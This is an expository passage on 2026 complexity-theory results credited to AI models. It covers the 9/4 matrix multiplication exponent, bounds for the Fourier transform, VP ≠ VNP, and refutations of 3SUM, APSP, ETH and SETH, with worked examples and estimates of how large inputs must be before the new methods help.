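Most of the progress after 1986 came from the *laser method*. It starts from another calculation that takes few multiplications and sets some of its variables to zero so that many separate matrix products remain. Between 1990 and August 2026, this method lowered the exponent by only 0.0043. Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved in 2015 that a wide class of its variants cannot lower the exponent below 2.3078.

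Many researchers still expected the true exponent to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions rested on "a sense of how the world should be". Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, and doubted it only because nobody had a strong argument for it. Gasarch recalled in Computational Complexity that he also judged possible exponents informally, considering 2.37117 too ugly to be the final answer but 2.25 pretty enough.

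### Tensors, prices and polynomials

Strassen also supplied the theory behind the 2026 results. A three-dimensional table called a *tensor* records which products go into which entry of the answer, with one direction for each of the two inputs and one for the output. For 2-by-2 matrices the table is 4 by 4 by 4 and contains eight 1s and 56 zeros. A *simple* tensor describes a calculation with a single multiplication, such as (a + d)(e + h), whose result may go into several entries of the answer. The *rank* of a tensor is the smallest number of simple tensors that add up to it. For 2-by-2 multiplication the rank is exactly 7, so no method can use fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

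Rank can overstate the number of multiplications a calculation needs, because an arithmetic circuit can multiply sums it has already computed. Suppose x, y, u and v are lists of n numbers, and we want the sum of the products of x and y, multiplied by the sum of the products of u and v. A circuit can find both sums and multiply them, using 2n + 1 multiplications. Writing the result as a sum of simple tensors takes n² terms, so for n = 1,000 the counts are 2,001 and 1,000,000. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, uses this kind of example to show how far rank and circuit size can differ for tensors with more than three directions. For matrix multiplication, which has three directions, rank and circuit size grow at the same rate.

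Strassen found a way to bound the rank of very large tensors without searching for the best decomposition. A *spectral point* is a function that assigns a number to every tensor. It assigns r to a set of r independent multiplications, and it never assigns a tensor a higher number than another tensor from which it can be derived. The numbers add when two calculations are placed side by side and multiply when one is nested inside the other. If r multiplications are enough for a calculation, every spectral point therefore assigns it at most r. Strassen proved that these are the only constraints on r for large nested calculations. A single spectral point with a high value is therefore enough to prove a lower bound on ω, but an upper bound has to hold for all of them.

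OpenAI's upper bound builds on the fact that multiplying polynomials takes few multiplications. One can multiply a + bx by c + dx with three multiplications instead of four by computing ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracting the first two from the third to get the middle coefficient. For polynomials with n coefficients each, 2n − 1 multiplications are enough instead of n², since one can evaluate both polynomials at 2n − 1 points, multiply the values and reconstruct the product. OpenAI derived other tensors from those for polynomial multiplication, and so obtained inequalities that every spectral point has to satisfy. These inequalities imply that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4.

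OpenAI released the result on 6 October, with a Lean proof, as one of 722 manuscripts, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It applied to the complex numbers. Within weeks Rafael Pass had found a separate, constructive proof, and Houxi Lü had extended the main step to other number systems. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved the bound over every *field*, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It also showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4. Strassen's theorem guarantees that a fast method exists but doesn't provide one, and no algorithm was written out until 27 October, when Shpilka (2026) gave one in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

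### Why no method can beat 9/4

The limit that Amanov and colleagues found applied only to arguments from polynomials. Before November, the known lower bounds for all methods were constant multiples of n². For example, Markus Bläser's bound was about 2.5n² multiplications, which does not show whether the exponent is greater than 2.

OpenAI's paper of 24 November proves that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. For every n from 2 upwards, an arithmetic circuit whose gates add, subtract, multiply or divide needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, however many additions it uses. Lower bounds rarely have an explicit constant like this 1/2. The new bound exceeds Bläser's once n is a little over 600.

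The proof is by contradiction. Maier (2026) describes its main steps in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof uses *tensor networks*, in which wires carrying bits join small tables of numbers. The value of a network is a sum over all settings of its internal wires, where each term is the product of the table entries that the setting selects. In OpenAI's networks, each table is indexed by at most three bits. Such a network can test whether all the words in a list are different, for example by sorting the list.

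The theorem behind OpenAI's circuit bound for element distinctness implies that no method can multiply matrices with an exponent clearly below 9/4. According to the theorem, the network's size per input bit must grow at least like a fixed power of the word length, even if one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. A method that fast could be used to replace the network with a smaller one that performs the same test, then to compress that one in the same way. Enough rounds of compression would bring the size below the theorem's minimum, which is a contradiction.

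The number 9/4 comes from geometry. Matrix multiplication involves two input matrices and an answer, and each pair of these shares one index. For example, the first matrix and the answer share their row numbers. We can picture the three matrices as the corners of a triangle. OpenAI gives each shared index a weight equal to the distance between its two corners, and adds up the three weights. Dividing the total by the weight of a bit that all three corners share gives a lower bound on ω.

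If the corners are points on a flat plane, this floor is always 2, because Zhou's formula for flat space sets the cost of the common bit at half the triangle's perimeter. OpenAI instead used a tripod whose three arms have length 1 and meet at the centre. The only path between two tips runs through the centre, so each pair of tips is 2 apart and the three distances add up to 6. The common bit costs 8/3, so the floor is 6 divided by 8/3, or 9/4.

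Zhou extended the result to calculations with k corners instead of three, in which every pair of corners shares an index with q values. Their rank grows like q to the power k²/4, which gives the same exponent as before, 9/4, when k = 3.

The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply, counting each operation as one. It also covers products of rectangular matrices. It doesn't cover division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing the exponent. The bound of n^(9/4)/2 for each n appears only in the written proof. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, about 258,000 lines of code including dependencies, and confirmed it with two independently written checkers.

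### Two matrices with 10,000 rows

For n = 10,000, n^(9/4) is 10⁹, so every arithmetic circuit needs at least 5 × 10⁸ multiplications or divisions, or five for each of the 10⁸ entries in the answer. The schoolbook method uses 10,000 multiplications per entry, or 10¹² in total. Four rounds of Strassen's trick, down to blocks of 625 by 625, reduce this to about 5.9 × 10¹¹.

The lower bound is more than a thousand times smaller than that, and nobody knows where in between the true minimum lies. The matching upper bound doesn't narrow the gap, because it concerns only the growth rate. If the new method took a million times n^(9/4) multiplications, it would beat the schoolbook method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, which have more than 10¹⁶ entries each. Computer scientists call an algorithm *galactic* if it beats simpler methods only on inputs too large to be practical.

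Even a method that needed no more operations than the floor would run much less than 2,000 times faster on real hardware, because the chip must also move data. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs at least 2 milliseconds for the schoolbook method's 2 × 10¹² operations, including additions. Reading both matrices and writing the answer moves 3 × 10⁸ numbers. At two bytes each, that takes 0.2 milliseconds if the chip moves 3 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from memory. No reduction in arithmetic could therefore make this product more than ten times faster on such a chip.

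### Machines and tasks outside the floor

The proof covers circuits that treat each entry as a single, indivisible number. A machine with access to the digits can find 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 by packing the numbers into 4,003 and 5,006 and multiplying them. The result is 20,039,018, and its middle digits, 039, are the answer. If a machine could multiply whole numbers of any length in one step and cut out digits, it could find every entry of the matrix product with one such multiplication. It would need only a constant multiple of n² steps, including the packing. Real machines take longer to multiply longer numbers, which cancels the gain. Still, the example shows why a lower bound for arithmetic circuits doesn't automatically apply to computers that work on bits.

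No one has proved a similar lower bound for Boolean circuits, so an exponent of 2 remains possible. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity that most people would bet on n^2.25 for Boolean circuits too and would expect a long wait for a proof, though he advised waiting 35 days.

The lower bound also applies only to finding the product exactly, for all possible matrices. Checking a claimed product takes less computation. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 multiplies the second matrix by a random column of numbers, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and compares this with the claimed product times the same random column. A wrong product almost always fails the comparison. The check takes 3n² multiplications, or 3 × 10⁸ for n = 10,000, which is below the lower bound of 5 × 10⁸ for finding the product.

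### The Fourier transform

A Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as the air pressure at successive moments, and finds how strongly each of N frequencies is present. Each output is a weighted sum of all N samples, so computing the outputs one by one takes about N² operations. The *fast Fourier transform*, or FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into even-numbered and odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results with one more weighted sum per output. Splitting the halves repeatedly in the same way gives log₂ N rounds of N sums each. For 2²⁰ samples, about a million, that is 21 million operations instead of about a trillion.

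For sixty years nobody knew whether the factor of log N was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI found that the transform can be computed in slightly fewer than N log N operations. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls the new method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". Aaronson put the new exponent of the logarithm at about 0.9999999999999, which would save less than a trillionth of the work at a million samples.

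On 24 November OpenAI settled the growth rate for *linear circuits*, whose gates each form a weighted sum of two earlier values, with any constants as weights. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that every such circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, and that N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any ε above zero. The two bounds therefore match except for an arbitrarily small power of the logarithm.

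Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the minimum number of gates grows as N log N if no weight in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. The *determinant* of the transform, which measures how much it stretches volumes, is N^(N/2). A gate with such small weights can at most double the largest determinant obtainable from the values computed so far, so the circuit needs at least (N/2) log₂ N gates, half as many as the FFT uses. Any circuit with fewer gates must use larger weights. These can magnify rounding errors, so the new circuits may lose some of the numerical reliability that makes the FFT useful.

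Without a limit on the weights, theorists had been unable to prove that any explicit transform of this kind needs more than a constant number of gates per sample. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant had connected the problem to *rigidity*, the number of entries one must change in a matrix to bring its rank below some level. OpenAI's lower bound follows this idea, showing that a small circuit would let one write the transform as a low-rank matrix plus a matrix with few nonzero entries. A scoring system like the one for matrix multiplication, which accounts for both rank and the number of nonzero entries, rules out such a decomposition.

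The proof of the upper bound starts with a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only the weights 1 and −1, and writes it as a product of many operators. If a circuit processes many signals together, with suitable sign changes, a polynomial gives almost all of the results exactly. The polynomial's degree grows only as the square root of the number of operators, which is presumably where the square root of log N comes from. The circuit then corrects the few wrong values, whose positions are known in advance.

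Both bounds have Lean proofs. For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new circuits could use at most about 4.5 times fewer gates than the FFT. This estimate leaves out the new circuits' unknown constant factor and the time needed to move data.

### The determinant and the permanent

For matrices and Fourier transforms, the best method now uses nearly as few operations as the lower bound allows, but for the *permanent* the gap is still very large. To compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, one picks n entries, exactly one from each row and column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all n! ways of picking. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out both for the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The determinant adds the products 45, 84 and 96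 and subtracts 105, 72 and 48, which gives 225 − 225 = 0. The permanent adds all six, which gives 225 + 225 = 450.

The determinant of a 20-by-20 matrix is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but computing it takes only a few thousand multiplications, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged. Such subtractions can turn all the entries below the diagonal into zeros, and the determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. But they can change the permanent. The matrix with rows 1 2 and 3 4 has permanent 10, and subtracting three times the top row from the bottom row changes the permanent to −2.

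If each row of a matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n matrix, apart from smaller factors, which is about a million for n = 20 but over 10³⁰ for n = 100.

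Valiant also proposed studying the permanent with arithmetic circuits, where a lower bound might be easier to prove. The class **VP**, named after him, contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial in n. The class **VNP** contains the polynomials obtained by summing a polynomial in VP over all 0/1 values of some of its variables. The permanent is in VNP because it can be written as a sum over all ways of marking matrix entries, using a polynomial that gives 0 unless the marks pick exactly one entry from each row and column. It is complete for VNP over most fields, so VP and VNP are equal over those fields only if the permanent has circuits of polynomial size.

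On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different. OpenAI posted its own about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Both came with Lean proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof has about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's spectral points to divide the problem into two cases, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity. A rank argument settles one case, and diagonalisation settles the other. Zhou later derived the same separation from the geometry of prices. When every pair of k corners shares an index, the exponent relating the size of the smallest circuit to the size of the inputs grows without limit as k increases, which would be impossible if VP and VNP were equal.

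The separation holds over every field, but the permanent is not an example of it in fields where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

### A floor far below the best known method

Anthropic proved that circuits for the permanent need at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). If the unknown constant in Anthropic's bound is set to 1 and the base to 2, the bound is n to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3). This exponent increases without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it exceeds n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

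On the same assumption, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would need about 2.9 million gates by Anthropic's bound and about 210,000 by OpenAI's. The matrix has a million entries, so OpenAI's figure is lower than the number of gates needed to read them. The best known methods take about 10³⁰¹ steps. The theorem shows that no polynomial is enough for all n, but it establishes almost nothing about how much computation is needed for any permanent that someone might want to compute.

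The result also limits how compactly a permanent can be written as a determinant. For 2-by-2 matrices, changing one sign is enough, because the permanent of the matrix with rows a b and c d is ad + bc, which is the determinant of the matrix with rows a −b and c d. For 3-by-3 matrices, changing signs isn't enough, and the smallest matrix whose determinant equals the permanent is 7 by 7. For n-by-n matrices, a matrix with 2ⁿ − 1 rows is always enough. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof from October that the number of rows must grow at least as fast as n³. By Aaronson's account, Anthropic's theorem raises this lower bound to exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), so no polynomial number of rows is enough. Neither company's proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the long research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed to prove a statement of this kind.

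These lower bounds, too, hold only for circuits that add and multiply. Gil concludes that if P equals NP, some trick must exist for computing permanents with operations on bits. That doesn't follow, because nobody has shown that a fast way to find solutions would give a fast way to count them exactly.

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker arithmetic circuits could be than Boolean ones. Deciding whether even a two-layer circuit of AND and OR gates can ever output "true" is NP-complete. For an arithmetic circuit in VP, one can test whether the polynomial it computes is always zero by evaluating it at a few random inputs, because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is zero at only a small fraction of the inputs, if they are drawn from a large enough range.

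Someone who doesn't need the exact permanent can often avoid this difficulty. If all the entries are zero or positive, a randomised method that Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published in 2004 estimates the permanent to within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, in polynomial time. To find whether the permanent of a matrix of whole numbers is odd or even, one can compute the determinant instead, because adding or subtracting the same product gives results of the same parity.

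## Conjectured minimum costs that were overturned in 2026

Theorists can't prove useful minimums for the compute needed to solve most of the problems people care about. For decades, they instead assumed that no method could do much better than the best one known on a few heavily studied problems, and derived minimums for hundreds of other problems from those assumptions. Such a minimum is called a *conditional lower bound* because it holds only if the assumption is true. In October 2026, AI models refuted four of the most widely used assumptions.

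The derivations rely on *reductions*, which are fast translations from one problem into another. For example, 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n integers add up to zero, translates into the problem of deciding whether three of n points in a plane lie on a straight line. Each number a becomes the point (a, a³), and three different numbers add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. The numbers −5, 2 and 3 become (−5, −125), (2, 8) and (3, 27), which lie on a line with slope 19. An algorithm that could find three points on a line in n^1.9 steps could therefore solve 3SUM in about n^1.9 steps. So if 3SUM takes about n² steps, finding the points does too.

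### Four hypotheses

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that, for some constant δ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n variables. If δ were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. Many reductions turn a formula into a network of proportional size, so ETH also implies exponential minimums for network problems, such as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour n points so that no two linked points match.

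The strong form, SETH, is about k-SAT, in which each clause contains up to k variables. As k grows, the known algorithms lose their advantage over trying all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables, and SETH is the conjecture that every algorithm must. Under SETH, for every ε above zero, there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

Theorists used SETH mostly for problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Splitting a formula's 40 variables into two halves of 20 gives each half about a million possible settings, and for each setting one can list the clauses it leaves unsatisfied. The formula has a solution exactly when some list from one half has no clause in common with some list from the other. Determining whether such a pair exists is the *orthogonal vectors* problem. With N lists on each side, comparing every pair takes N² comparisons. A method that took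 N^1.9 steps would solve a formula with n variables in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which contradicts SETH. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk encoded such lists as strings to show that, under SETH, no algorithm can compute *edit distance* in many fewer steps than the square of the strings' length. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another, and the textbook method takes about 10¹² steps for two strings of a million letters.

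The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. The *all-pairs shortest paths* problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of junctions in a road network. Textbook methods take O(n³) steps for n junctions, and the APSP hypothesis is that no algorithm can lower the exponent. If so, it would also take about n³ steps to find the smallest distance within which a single fire station could reach every junction.

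Most specialists trusted these hypotheses. In the 2026 conference paper *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still described the 3SUM hypothesis as central to the field. SETH had more doubters. In undated slides titled *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams argued that it was false but called this a minority opinion.

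### 3SUM and shortest paths

An algorithm found by Anthropic's model Claude refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in early October. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplified and extended it. For integers of polynomial size, the algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995). Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

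Older reductions had already translated both problems into a question about unweighted networks. The network has two large groups of N points each and a small middle group of D points. The question is whether certain pairs of points, one from each large group, have a middle point linked to both. This can be determined by multiplying an N-by-D matrix by a D-by-N matrix, because each entry of the product counts the middle points that a pair shares. But at most N²/√D of the N² entries matter. Computing those one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and computing the entire product takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm takes O(N²/D^0.063) operations, which is fewer than the number of entries in the product.

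The new algorithm modifies a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. As in Strassen's method, the recursion ends in many small multiplications, each of which can contribute to several entries of the answer. The new algorithm skips every multiplication that contributes only to unwanted entries. Each wanted entry needs one multiplication that no other entry uses, which could limit the savings. But the entries share all their other multiplications, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that this sharing is enough to bring the total below N².

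None of this is practical yet. The simplest version of the algorithm requires N to be at least D^18, so even with four middle points the matrices would need 69 billion rows. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous". Even ignoring the constants, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than n² for a billion numbers, and it falls to half of n² only at about 2^1250 numbers.

The effect on the theory was much larger, because a reduction that shows one problem to be hard also works as an algorithm. Theorists had proved that many problems are equivalent to APSP, including the fire station problem and comparing two tree-shaped structures, so they all now have algorithms with an exponent below 3. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, November 2026) gives a different algorithm for 3SUM and extends it to finding k numbers with a given sum for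 every odd k, which refutes the corresponding hypothesis for those k.

Some proven lower bounds for APSP still hold. A 1970 proof shows that a program using only additions and minimums needs on the order of n³ operations. The new algorithm also multiplies and subtracts, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### How the new 3-SAT algorithms work

On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. The next day Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found on 16 October after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Apart from a polynomial factor, both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in this many steps:

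2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(δn) for every δ above zero. Since the same bound holds for every fixed clause length k, it refutes SETH as well. Both companies produced Lean proofs. Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity that OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound.

Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs, giving up some speed for simplicity. In late November, according to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which gives an elementary, self-contained proof in 18 pages.

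Counting is easy when a formula splits. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause connects the groups, one can count the solutions for each group and multiply, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this. OpenAI's paper describes a method that gets around the problem by changing the formula gradually until it does split, and then calculating back to the original. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate this with an example that has three variables:

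(x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z)

This formula has five solutions. Four have y true, and the fifth has y false and both x and z true. We can also count them with arithmetic. If true is 1 and false is 0, the clause x ∨ y gets the score 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two clauses' scores for each assignment and adding the products for all eight assignments gives 5.

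The clauses share y, so we can't count each clause's solutions separately and multiply. In the second clause only, we replace y with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number. When T is 0, the formula is unchanged. When T is 1, the second clause becomes z ∨ z, which shares no variables with the first. The clause x ∨ y has three solutions and z has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 5 − 2T for every T, although it only counts solutions when T is 0 or 1. If we know that the total is 3 at T = 1 and falls by 2 for each unit of T, we can work out that it is 5 at T = 0.

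In a large formula the total is a polynomial of higher degree, so the algorithm has to evaluate it at several values of T. At each value it also finds the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These rates take a lot of computation, because the formula splits only at the chosen value of T and not at nearby values. The algorithm also can't cut every connection at once, so it leaves groups of variables connected through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, and tries every combination of summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. OpenAI's construction balances the two kinds of work so that each group's share of the variables shrinks as n grows.

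That method has (log log n)² in its exponent. OpenAI obtained its better bound with tensor networks, which are tables connected to one another. It used them again a month later in its lower bound for matrix multiplication, and Anthropic's algorithm also uses them. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) builds a tensor network for a formula. The tables check whether each clause holds and whether all copies of a variable have the same value, so the network's value is the number of solutions. The approach can handle constraints on up to n^0.9 variables each, as long as the number of constraints is proportional to n.

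Anthropic's algorithm arranges the network as K tables with a bundle of wires between every two. A wire amounts to a test of whether the bits at its ends, a and b, are equal, and one can write that test as a sum of two terms:

½ + ½(−1)^a(−1)^b

Each term separates a from b, so the wire disappears. Doing this for one wire saves no work, because it replaces the two values of the bit with two terms. The algorithm saves work by rewriting the tests on many wires together as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Adding up each term takes little computation if the algorithm merges the tables in an order suited to that term. The algorithm then applies the same method to the merged tables.

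*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the savings build up. Each level of the recursion squares the number of tables, K, which doubles log K. It also multiplies the cost exponent per wire by a constant factor, about 1/√2 in the best version. Two levels then halve the exponent and quadruple log K, so the exponent shrinks like 1/√(log K). If K is a fixed power of n, this gives the √(log n) in the bound.

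### How large a formula has to be

Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2. The number of steps is then 2 to the power of n times the fraction in this table:

| Variables n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2^1000 | 0.32 |
| 2^10000 | 0.13 |

Trying all combinations corresponds to a fraction of 1. Randomised algorithms from before 2026 solve 3-SAT in about 1.31ⁿ steps, which corresponds to 0.39. Even on this generous assumption, the new bound would beat them only for formulas with more than about 2^560 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

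The true constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithms do anything other than try every combination. The main method tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The better method, from an appendix, does the same on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

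Passing Szeider's threshold doesn't mean the algorithm is faster than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. They found that the proof guarantees a gain only if the total number of variables and clauses exceeds 2 to the power of a billion.

Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds, but they are still far too large to reach in practice. Majdoddin compared it with the best older algorithms and improved several of its steps, which lowered the threshold for formulas with as many clauses as variables from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the improved version still needs about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Better constants alone can't make the general threshold practical, because Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can be guaranteed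 to gain on general formulas below about 2^6000 variables.

Practical solvers use another approach, conflict-driven clause learning. A solver guesses values for some variables and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. This can take exponential time, but it often solves industrial formulas with very many variables. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicted that the new algorithm will never beat clause learning. The thresholds support that prediction for existing algorithms, though future versions are harder to be sure about.

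### Which conditional bounds survived

Some of ETH's consequences failed with it, though Fortnow pointed out that its failure doesn't make all of them false. Three-colouring a network of n points and finding its largest group of mutually linked points both translate into satisfiability without much growth, so both now have algorithms that take fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every c above zero, once n is large enough.

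The refutation brings no faster algorithm for some other problems, because they grow too much when translated into a formula. The travelling salesperson problem, for example, still takes about 2ⁿ steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected set of points. A natural way to express connectedness is to record each point's parent in a tree. With 1,000 points, each parent's label takes 10 bits, so the formula has 10,000 variables. In general, n points need about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is larger than the √(log n) that the new algorithms save.

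Most bounds based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form if ETH is replaced with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes this replacement and proves that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this claim, because n log log n / √(log n) eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε.

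Under SH, a bound depends on how much a reduction enlarges the formula. If a formula with s variables and clauses becomes an instance of size about s^b, no algorithm can solve the new problem in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps on inputs of size L. For example, drawing a formula in the plane without crossings can take about s² elements, so bounds for planar graphs have a square root in the exponent. In the table, o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than n.

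| Problem | Running times excluded by ETH | Running times excluded by SH, for every ε above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Three-colouring n points | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Travelling salesperson with n points in three-dimensional space | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |

Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research irrelevant. They have a good case, since 1,000^0.99 is 933 and few people would care about the difference between 2^933 and 2^1000 steps. But SH can't support bounds where a log n factor in the exponent matters.

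Several conditional bounds have lost their support even though nobody has refuted them:

- Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that it is now open whether one can find three points on a line in fewer than about n² steps. The reduction translates 3SUM into the line problem and not the other way round, so the new 3SUM algorithm doesn't help.
- ETH implied that nobody can find k mutually linked points among n in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, whatever the function f. Its failure removes that argument without providing such an algorithm. Zhou lists a more precise conjecture about the same problem among those that recent work has refuted.
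- SETH was the reason to believe that orthogonal vectors needs nearly N² steps even if the lists cover only slightly more than log N clauses.

The new algorithms count against SETH but not against the lower bound for edit distance. They need clauses of bounded length, while Backurs and Indyk's proof works for formulas with any number of clauses of any length. Brunner and colleagues confirm that it is still open whether any algorithm can solve these unrestricted formulas in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in m, where n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. If none can, computing the edit distance between two long strings still takes time nearly quadratic in their length.

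### What the missing shortcuts were worth as evidence

The main evidence for all four hypotheses was that many people had looked for better algorithms and failed. Reductions seemed to strengthen this evidence, because a faster algorithm for any problem equivalent to APSP would have refuted the APSP hypothesis. Researchers working on tree comparison or road networks were therefore testing it, whether or not they meant to. In Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch counted one success among four favourite assumptions, because 3SUM, APSP and ETH had failed and only the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate solutions, had turned out to be true.

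This record suggests that failed searches are weak evidence about exact exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unneeded multiplications using a matrix method from 1990, without success. The version that worked relies on identities from the early 1980s, so experts already had the right general idea and the right tools but had not combined them.

Failed searches for faster algorithms were better evidence against large savings than against small ones. The new exponents are lower by only 0.0008 and 0.0005, and the 3-SAT algorithms save nothing on any formula that a computer could store. A programmer who had relied on the old hypotheses to decide which programs to write would have lost nothing so far.

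There had been reason to doubt the 3SUM conjecture. About n log² n comparisons between sums of a few input numbers are enough to solve 3SUM, if one ignores the work of choosing which sums to compare. No comparable result was known for satisfiability, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggested in early October that refuting SETH might require different techniques. Different techniques did refute it that same month, so the lack of such a result had not been good evidence for SETH.

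Two other long searches for faster methods succeeded in 2026, although neither refuted a hypothesis of this kind. A *minimum spanning tree* is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that is provably as fast as any deterministic method based on comparing weights, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. The 2026 result shows that linear time is enough, which matches the time needed to read the network. *Linear programming* means finding the best solution that satisfies a list of linear constraints, such as a factory's best production plan when materials are limited. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that on 24 November OpenAI released an algorithm for this problem whose number of arithmetic steps is polynomial and doesn't depend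 on how many digits the numbers have.

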